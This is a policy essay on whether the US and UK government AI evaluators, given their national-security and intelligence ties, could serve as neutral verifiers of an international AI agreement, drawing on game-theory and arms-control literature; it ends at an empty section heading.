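# Whether government AI evaluators with national security missions can serve as neutral international verifiers

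## What government AI evaluators do and what neutrality requires

Government AI evaluators are state bodies that test what advanced AI models can do and how they behave. The United States and the United Kingdom run the two best known, and Japan, Canada, Singapore, France and others have similar bodies. They work mostly at the national level, telling their own governments which models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and helping AI companies fix the weaknesses they find. Whether they could also check that states keep an international agreement on AI is a newer and harder question.

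The question became a little less hypothetical on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an AI agreement among the G20, which includes both the United States and China. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's evaluator.

An agreement on the most capable AI would have to constrain the United States and China above all. But the people who know how to test frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached, work mostly in the countries that build those models or in their close allies. So the states best able to verify compliance are the rivals the agreement would constrain. A new international body would not solve this problem quickly, because it would have to hire from the same small pool. Kore and Dhawan report in *The Global Landscape of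 AI Safety Institutes* that several national institutes already struggle to attract and keep technical staff, since the leading AI companies pay substantially more.

### Evaluation and verification

Evaluation means testing a model to learn its capabilities and behaviour. Evaluators run the model through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also attack it as a hostile user would, which is called red-teaming. They measure how much the model adds to what a person could do alone, and they watch it work as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human direction. Kore and Dhawan note that the British evaluator does not claim these tests can certify any system as safe.

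A model's scores depend heavily on choices the evaluator makes, including how much computation the model may use for each answer, what counts as a correct answer, and how hard the testers work at elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. Two honest laboratories can make these choices differently and report different scores for the same model. For this reason, the evaluators' international network spent part of 2026 writing common guidance on these choices, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

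Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement, by means the other parties can trust. Suppose two states agreed not to release any model that can break into a power grid's control system without human help. A skilled evaluator could build a simulated grid and report whether a given model gets in. The other government would also want to know whether the tested model is the same one the company is selling, whether the company has kept back a stronger one, and whether the testers tried as hard with their own country's model as with the foreign one. The testers' effort matters because a half-hearted test of a dangerous model can produce the same low score as a thorough test of a harmless one.

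Greater skill at testing does not solve these problems. If anything, it makes an evaluator better able to produce a misleading result that outsiders cannot fault. Verifiers also have to keep up with fast-changing AI systems. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, whom Kore and Dhawan quote, warn that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may be a poor guide to the next. A company can respond by testing again, but a treaty partner would first need to know that the other side had made a change.

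"Verification" can also mean outside experts checking companies, which is easy to confuse with checking whether states keep their commitments. Burnham uses the word in this sense in his principles for the G20, which include independent verification of AI development, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A government that already trusts Britain can accept British help in checking a company, but accepting British findings about whether it has broken its own commitments is a different matter.

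### The American and British evaluators and their network

The American evaluator has had three names in three years. The US government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The third name dates from autumn 2026 and is the title of NIST's public statement of the center's duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This change was probably caused by President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center's published assessments of Chinese models use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

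CAISSI makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses the systems of what NIST calls adversaries, and coordinates its work with defence and intelligence agencies. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, the successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in as director.

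Britain's evaluator began as a taskforce in April 2023, then became the AI Safety Institute, and took its present name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*, and the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It tests leading models before their release, an arrangement that dates from promises the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic made to the prime minister in 2023. Its first duty is to advise its own government.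 Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave a warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Burnham drew on it when he made his G20 proposal.

The two bodies have tested models together, and since 2024 both have belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at talks in San Diego in December 2025, and that Britain became its coordinator. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, the AI Security Institute listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore,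 the United Kingdom and the United States.

China is not a member of the network, although it has state-linked testing bodies of its own. The network does not carry out inspections, but its members are now settling how to measure a model without one of the two states that an agreement would most need. The members also do not take part only as scientists. NIST (2026) announced in February that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Much of the resulting guidance is technical advice about settings, scoring and record-keeping, and Chinese engineers might well find little in it to object to, but their government would still be adopting rules it had no part in writing.

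### Open-weight and closed models

What an evaluator can do without permission depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with enough computing power can test it privately for as long as they like. A closed model stays on the developer's machines. Outsiders can question it as customers, but the developer decides which version they use, can record their questions, and can shut their accounts. Evaluators need the developer's consent for serious testing of a closed model, either before release or with safeguards switched off.

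Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, while the most capable American ones are closed. CAISI therefore did not need permission from Beijing or the developers to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and, later, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. A Chinese evaluator does not have the same freedom with the best American models. The AI Security Institute found that both Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

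A deal on mutual testing would give Washington little it does not already have for models whose weights are published. But an agreement on dangerous capabilities would also have to cover stronger models that the same companies are still training or have decided not to release. Open weights reveal nothing about those models, so each side would need the other's consent to test them.

### Four properties of a neutral verifier

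A verifier is the person or body whose findings the parties use to judge compliance. "Neutral" can mean four things, and a verifier may be neutral in some of these senses but not others. For each sense, at least one national evaluator is not neutral. In most of these cases, the evaluator is doing what its government set it up to do.

Neutral staff are loyal to no party. In September 2026 the British government announced Jade Leung's appointment as both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This is sensible for a national institute because it puts expertise close to decisions. But nobody at an international verifier could hold both posts, because a foreign government would have to wonder whether that person was reading the file on its model as a verifier or as a security adviser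 to another state.

A neutral verifier has no party to the dispute in its chain of command, because even an honest tester can have a superior who rewrites the report. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to industry. The account rests on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Even without this account, a rival state could question CAISI's neutrality, because the center belongs to a department whose secretary sits in the president's cabinet, which puts one party in its chain of command.

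Neutrality also requires that no party make private use of the data. Besides helping to determine whether a model complies, testing reveals ways to defeat its safeguards and gives a fair idea of how far its developer has progressed. The AI Security Institute lists sharing findings with allies as one of its purposes. If it examined an unreleased Chinese model under an agreement and continued to work as it does now, it would share what it learned with governments that compete with China, including information irrelevant to compliance.

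Finally, every party should be able to check the results, but evaluators have good reasons to keep some material secret. Canada's institute argues for openness in general but accepts that evaluators should withhold their chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test material, along with what they learn about defeating safeguards. Publication could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on the questions until the scores became meaningless. NIST began a programme in July 2026 that measures models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Secret questions improve evaluation but weaken verification, because a state that fails a secret test has only the evaluator's word for it. CAISSI went further in 2026 and stopped publishing its research, so a rival has nothing to check.

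### Neutral and acceptable

Whether a verifier is neutral is a separate question from whether the parties accept it, and they may accept one that is plainly partial. A house buyer who does not trust the seller's surveyor may still accept his measurements if she knows he will tend to flatter the house and her own surveyor measures alongside him. A scrupulously neutral body, meanwhile, may be unacceptable because it lacks the skill to test a frontier model, or because a government will not let any outsider near its unreleased systems.

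Some AI test results can already be checked without putting much trust in the evaluator, even if it isn't neutral. AISI publishes its test harness, Inspect, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records the results. If AISI published a score for GLM-5.2 together with the tasks and settings behind it, a Chinese laboratory could run the same test on the same weights and see whether it got the same score. AISI's staff would still work for the British government and answer to a British minister, but that would matter much less.

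The other party's experts could not do such a rerun remotely on a closed model, so they would have to be present or receive the full record afterwards. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that a test that looks only at the outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, can miss a huge mistake along the way. Experts checking for a rigged test would likewise need to see every step, not just the final score.

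Checks of this kind protect the parties against a false report but do much less to protect confidential information. A colleague working alongside a tester can catch a doctored score, but she cannot stop him from remembering how the model works and telling his own government. The more of the record the parties share in order to check each other, the more information a tester can pass on. A government that fears for its developers' secrets may therefore turn down an evaluator even if it would fully believe the evaluator's reports.

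## What a rival can learn from a biased evaluator

Chinese officials can often learn something from an American report on a Chinese model, even though they know whom its writers work for, because a partisan evaluator may still report differently on a dangerous model than on a harmless one. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have studied how far a listener should believe a source with interests of its own, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their theories were not designed for AI and simplify a great deal, but they suggest that bias matters less than one might expect if the listener knows its direction and can check some of the evidence.

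### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver cannot check the message, and the sender faces no penalty for lying. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Suppose an evaluator privately knows how dangerous an AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A foreign government will decide how strictly to restrict the model, on the same scale, and wants the restriction to match the danger. The evaluator wants a restriction stricter than that by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal. If the government took the evaluator's numbers at face value, the evaluator would add b to all of them, so the government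 cannot do so. It can believe a coarser report, one that gives only the band in which the danger lies. The number of bands, N, can be as large as this condition allows:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b at 0.01, the evaluator can credibly distinguish seven bands of danger. With b at 0.1 it can distinguish only two, below 0.3 and above it, and from 0.25 upwards it can convey nothing. The two-band report is believable because exaggerating would bring a stricter restriction than the evaluator wants. The government sets its restriction at the middle of the reported band, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the true danger is 0.2, the evaluator would like a restriction of 0.3, which is much closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "low".

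Crawford and Sobel proved that reports take this banded form under fairly general assumptions. (In their *Corrigendum*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.) Crawford and Sobel also showed, under further assumptions, that reports become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike. This is discouraging for rivals, because an evaluator that wants a foreign model condemned whatever the facts has no reason to moderate its reports, and a rival can learn nothing from its unsupported claims.

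Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, found an important case in which a source with no stake in the dispute is not the best one. Two states are bargaining. One is content with the status quo but does not know whether the other would fight to change it. A mediator with imperfect information about this advises the contented state on whether it needs to make a concession. She dislikes conflict and may also favour one side. If she cares only about peace, she will always warn that the opponent is ready to fight, because a concession makes conflict less likely whether or not the warning is true. The contented state can work this out, so it ignores her.

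Take the simplest version, in which her advice decides whether the state concedes everything or nothing. She believes the opponent would back down with probability q. Let g be what she herself gains if her listener keeps what is in dispute, and c what a conflict would cost her. She will honestly advise standing firm only if

q × g > (1 − q) × c

The condition fails for a mediator who favours neither side, because her g is zero. So she must favour her listener, but not so much that she would advise standing firm even when she thinks the opponent will fight.

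Kydd gives two examples. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, warned Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falklands, but failed to persuade him. Haig admitted that he sympathised with the British. In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, the envoy of Russia, which was close to Serbia, gave the Serbs a similar warning about NATO and seems to have persuaded them. Two cases prove little, and Kydd acknowledges a dispute over whether Russia was still on Serbia's side by 1999.

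The argument about mediators also applies fairly well to verifiers. Suppose an international body's budget and standing depend on the survival of an AI agreement. Reporting a violation could end the agreement, so the body has a motive to clear everyone. Even if it were impartial between the United States and China, its clearance of an American model would not reassure Beijing much. Beijing would learn more from a clearance by an evaluator that shared its fears and would have reported a violation if it had found one.

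Bias does not always help a mediator, however. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), Kydd found that mediators trying to persuade two parties that they can trust each other are ineffective if they are biased towards one side or want only cooperation. Moderate views help, as does a reputation for honesty that the mediator wants to keep. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues also looked for sources of credibility other than bias. They argue, for instance, that mediators from democracies risk more by lying because their countries' news media are more likely to expose them. That may help the British and American evaluators, but only if journalists can see enough of their work to catch a lie.

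### Reading a source with a known bias

Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, treated the adviser more simply, as someone who recommends each option with fixed probabilities that may lean one way, rather than someone who schemes. Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker can sometimes do better with biased advice, even if it is no easier to get than other advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. A recommendation against an adviser's known leanings can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

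Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how this works. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's AI model violates an agreement. A neutral evaluator flags 90% of violations but also, by mistake, 10% of compliant cases. If it flags this model, the chance of a violation becomes

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 69%

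If it clears the model, the chance falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%.

An evaluator hostile to the rival might flag 95% of violations and 60% of compliant cases. If 200 of 1,000 cases were violations, it would flag 190 of them and 480 of the 800 compliant cases, so only 28% of its flags would be correct. It would clear the other 330 cases, of which 10 would be violations. Its clearance would therefore lower the chance of a violation from 20% to 3.0%, almost as far as the neutral evaluator's would.

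An evaluator friendly to the tested state has the opposite strengths. The last column of the table shows one that flags 40% of violations and 5% of compliant cases. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| | Neutral | Hostile | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of violations flagged | 90% | 95% | 40% |
| Share of compliant cases flagged | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of violation after a flag | 69% | 28% | 67% |
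| Chance of violation after a clearance | 2.7% | 3.0% | 14% |

A third country should therefore change its view a lot when an American evaluator finds that a Chinese model follows the rules, but only a little when it finds a violation. However, a hostile evaluator finds compliance too rarely. In this example, it clears only 40% of compliant cases, while the neutral evaluator clears 90%, so a state that kept every promise would still face an accusation most of the time.

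Asking both sides' evaluators does not automatically fix this. Suppose the hostile and friendly evaluators make their errors independently. When the hostile one flags a model and the friendly one clears it, the two reports cancel exactly in this example, and the chance of a violation returns to 20%. This would happen 57% of the time, whether or not the model was in violation, so more often than not a government that heard both would learn nothing.

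The calculation also treats the evaluators' reporting habits as fixed. A hostile evaluator that could choose its reports freely and faced no penalty for false ones would flag every model. Its rare clearances would disappear, and its flags would carry no information. For the numbers in the table to hold, something has to make the evaluator clear a good share of compliant models against its own government's wishes. Professional pride or fear that someone will rerun the test might be enough.

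### Evidence that a source can withhold but not forge

Many sources offer evidence as well as opinions. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theoretical work into cheap talk and models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify whatever he gets.

Suppose an agreement requires ten named tests, and a state's evaluator publishes the results of only seven. A suspicious rival will assume that the other three went as badly as possible. If any of them went better than that, the evaluator gains by publishing it. The evaluator therefore withholds only the worst possible results, which the rival has already assumed. The rival learns all ten results, even though the evaluator would have preferred to hide some.

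Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that this reasoning requires a decision-maker who is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the source wants. Such a decision-maker may need no competing source. If he is naive or badly informed, adding a second interested party does not generally protect him, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Knowing the relevant variables is difficult in AI testing. A rival who does not know that the evaluator ran thirty tests and published the ten that suited it best will not notice that results are missing. It would help if the parties agreed on the tests beforehand and required a record of every run.

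Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn and cannot verify what they say. Consulting the second expert is always worthwhile if the two lean in opposite directions, and never if they lean the same way. Even with opposed experts, the decision-maker does not learn everything from one round of reports, but she may if the experts can answer each other in an extended debate. In the example of the two evaluators, a bare "violation" from one side and a bare "no violation" from the other cancelled out. A listener can learn more if the American testers have to say which task the model completed and the Chinese testers can reply that the task contained a planted hint. This is the main theoretical argument for putting rival testers in the same room.

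The argument depends on who makes the final decision. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a decision-maker who delegates to two experts prefers them to have equal biases rather than opposite ones. An agreement that let opposed evaluators jointly decide the verdict would therefore need a different justification from one that let governments hear both and judge for themselves.

### Inspection that reveals too much

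Before a government can decide what to believe from a report, the rival must agree to allow the testing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why the rival may refuse even if it has nothing to hide.

In their theory one state can secretly arm and another can monitor it. Without a deal, the second state may respond with a costly arms build-up or a war. A deal would spare both of them these costs, but it has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make cheating likely enough to come to light that the first state will not try it, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also not teach the monitoring state so much that it would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. They call this the security requirement. If t is the probability that monitoring detects cheating, a deal with inspections is possible only when

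t(min) ≤ t ≤ t(max)

where the lower limit comes from transparency and the upper one from security. The lower limit rises with the temptation to cheat, and the upper one falls when inspections expose more secrets. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no level of inspection works. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results survive when both states can arm, which is closer to the position of the United States and China.

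The theory implies that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the parties could inspect more closely. In the theory, distrust prevents arms control only when inspection also reveals information beyond compliance.

An honest inspector does not solve this problem. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never produces a false accusation, and their argument does not require anyone to lie. An American tester could truthfully report that an unreleased Chinese model complies, and China would still be worse off than before the inspection, because the US government would also have whatever else she learned about the model. Better testing methods may make this worse, since a more thorough examination reveals more about the model.

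Sometimes a state most wants to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. An AI developer could have a similar motive if it has fallen behind or if its government has boasted about it.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. A thorough inspection had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces, where weapons work could have been hidden. But he also lived there, and the office responsible for concealing weapons also ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that he resisted because inspections could have exposed him to the United States, which was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials mostly took his resistance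 as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman rely on another scholar's study of captured recordings and other records, and the more usual explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a rival may also read too much into a state's refusal of AI testing.

Transparency and security conflict more for some technologies than for others. The great powers were able to limit battleships in the 1920s without inspections because spies and newspapers could count them. Open-weight models are the nearest equivalent in AI, since a foreign government can test them without entering anyone's premises. Closed and unreleased models are more like interwar aircraft factories, which could switch quickly from civilian to military production. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the problem that states want to restrain the military uses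 of a technology without giving up its civilian ones. The same AI model may help a customer repair software and an attacker break into it, so a test for the dangerous ability has to examine a valuable commercial product.

Careful design can sometimes reduce the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged the risk acceptable. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence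 than with protecting its strength. Political change may matter more generally. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

Coe and Vaynman also consider handing the inspection to a third party, which would see everything and announce only whether the state had complied. In principle this removes the conflict, but both states must believe that the third party will report any violation it finds and that neither rival's spies can get at what it has seen. A British evaluator checking a Chinese model might convince Washington that it would report violations, but it would struggle to convince Beijing that American spies couldn't get at what it saw while it shares findings with its allies.

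### Mistakes, collusion and secret evidence

The theories allow for error, but usually only error of a known size. Even the neutral evaluator in the Bayes example wrongly flags one compliant case in ten. If it tested ten compliant models independently, it would have a 65% chance of falsely accusing at least one. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions much, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state may be punished even though it complied.

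Mistakes that nobody knows about are worse than a known bias. A reader can discount an American evaluator's hostility because its direction is obvious, but she can't correct for a flaw in a test that both countries' evaluators believe to be sound. If neither team has found how to draw out a model's most dangerous ability, both will clear the model, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation. Opposed interests give the teams a reason to look for each other's mistakes but don't make them better at finding the ones they share.

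The case for opposed evaluators also assumes that they stay opposed. Washington and Beijing might each overlook the other's violations, or both might want the rest of the world to believe that their models are safe. Their evaluators would then be biased in the same direction, and Krishna and Morgan show that a second opinion adds nothing in that case. The two governments might accept this, since each would know roughly what the other was doing, but other countries in a wider agreement would learn no more from two reports than from one.

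Secrecy especially weakens true accusations. Even if the hostile evaluator has caught a real violation, its accusation alone raises the probability of one only to 28%, so it needs to show proof. That proof may be a working method for making the model attack a computer network. Publishing the method would help criminals, while showing it privately to the accused state would reveal how the evaluator finds violations and help the state hide the next one. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar "disclosure dilemma" in arms control, where revealing evidence of cheating can damage a state's ability to detect it later. Outsiders can't distinguish an evaluator that withholds evidence for this reason from one that has none.

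## The American and British evaluators' legal duties and intelligence ties

A government that receives an accusation it cannot check will want to know whom the accuser works for. Much of this information is public for the American and British evaluators, but little of it is in legislation. The American center exists by executive decision, although *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put it into law. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can change the center's duties with a press statement, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

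### From safety institute to assessor of rivals

Under President Biden the institute worked on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25, that made the institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing. The memorandum left classified tests of models' hacking ability to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. A month later the institute began chairing the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, whose members included the NSA, the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and ten national laboratories.

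The intelligence ties are therefore older than the 2025 name change, and restoring the word "safety" would not remove them. Lutnick made rivalry an explicit part of the job. Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center assesses "the state of international AI competition" and searches adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and "malign foreign influence". It works with the intelligence agencies to design and carry out tests.

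The center also collaborates with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that restricts exports. In January 2025 that bureau put Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, on its trade blacklist. The center later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The blacklisting and the assessment may be unrelated, but if Z.ai let the center examine an unreleased model, it would be giving access to a department that already restricts what Americans may sell to the company.

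In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration gave the center a narrower instruction, to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. That month Trump also barred federal agencies from using models with ideological biases, a political condition that applies to American models too. But a verifier of an agreement on dangerous capabilities would have no reason to test how a model answers questions about Taiwan, because the answers have no bearing on whether the model can attack a power grid.

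The latest change of name, to CAISSI, hardly touched the duties. NIST lists the same six as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and small differences in how it refers to its own staff. (The clause on promoting American industry is also still there.)

### The order of 2 June 2026

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave the lead in testing advanced models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process", or secret set of tests, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department officials.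 The wording leaves some doubt about whether he only sets the threshold or also rules on individual models, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes him as deciding which models qualify.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary scheme for early access. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come well after this limited one. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for new models.

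The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the head of NIST, CAISI's parent body, when they design the tests and the access scheme, but the NSA's director does not have to consult him about the threshold. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed in May over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). After the order, some officials complained that Trump had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

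Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot opt out of the assessment. The NSA may or may not tell the company the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark. An American company can at least complain to its senator, but a Chinese company whose treaty compliance depended on the same secret tests could complain only to its own government, which could not see the tests either.

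The order also creates a new target for spies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, and that companies in the scheme may face probing questions about their models' design and training data. A foreign developer would have to worry about both, even if all American officials kept their word.

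In August the White House told major developers that the scheme would leave out open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, although the NSA can download those itself.

### The NSA as tester and user

On 5 June Trump signed a broader directive on AI in defence and intelligence, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Intelligence and defence agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, and the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Department. In it he also rescinded NSM-25, the presidential document that had made the center the main contact for developers, although NIST still describes the center that way.

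Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in late August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government machines, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. Using a model through the company's service would reveal much less about it than running a copy on government machines.

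The NSA has its own uses for such models. Unnamed current and former officials told the New York Times, according to Defense One's summary, that the agency was experimenting with a version of Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of American military networks. They said it was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If they are right, the agency that decides when a model's hacking ability is dangerous also wants models with that ability. If it tested an unreleased Chinese model for a treaty and saw it break into a network by an unknown method, it would want to keep the method for intelligence work, even though a verifier should use it only to report the violation.

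The intelligence agencies' influence grew again in October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force coordinates federal AI policy and answers to the president and his chief of staff. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) lists other leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but none from the Commerce Department. The force has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. If the count began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

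The evidence does not show that CAISSI now works for the intelligence chief. The Associated Press did not say which White House office the center's officials had been asked to report to. Some of its sources thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, saw Clayton's appointment as a sign of a push to treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy.

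### Duties on paper and work in practice

CAISI's list of duties stayed almost the same from June 2025 to November 2026, but its position changed a great deal, which is a reason not to rely too much on mandates. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director after a few days, partly, some officials felt, because of a feud with Anthropic, his former employer. In May it had the center take down an announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and in June it told the center to stop publishing its assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that testing still continued, citing two people familiar with the center's work.

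In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which the administration later lifted, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The department's own testers seem to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer found that their evaluation had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president.

The ban on publishing had at least one exception. By about 9 June, officials had told the center to stop publishing, yet NIST still posted the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai released a week later. One case does not show that the center publishes its assessments of Chinese models and withholds those of American ones. If it does, however, outsiders will see only part of its work, and a suspicious reader will assume that the rest is less flattering to American companies.

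Some of the pressure for openness comes from rivalry with China. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible, arguing that this helps the whole research community. He also praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". Even if Budd's motives are partly competitive, Beijing would benefit from more published evidence because its experts could check whatever the center released.

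Some of the American rules are secret. Trump ordered a classified annex to the June memorandum within 90 days, so a foreign government that read every public document would still not know the full instructions.

### Britain's partners in defence and intelligence

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, it also announced the institute's partners. AISI would assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director, as Transformer first reported. Having worked at GCHQ does not mean the director still worked for it, and other people run AISI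 now, but a Chinese official assessing the institute would probably notice the appointment.

Britain has nevertheless kept its evaluator in a stronger position than the United States has. AISI is the British government's main office for frontier AI and works with the intelligence agencies as partners, whereas in the United States the NSA has taken over the central judgement about cyber risk. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The reports may understate CAISI's contribution, since the companies might not publish everything it told them. Still, a government looking for technical skill would probably turn to AISI first, which makes AISI's intelligence ties more important.

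### What each government passes to its allies

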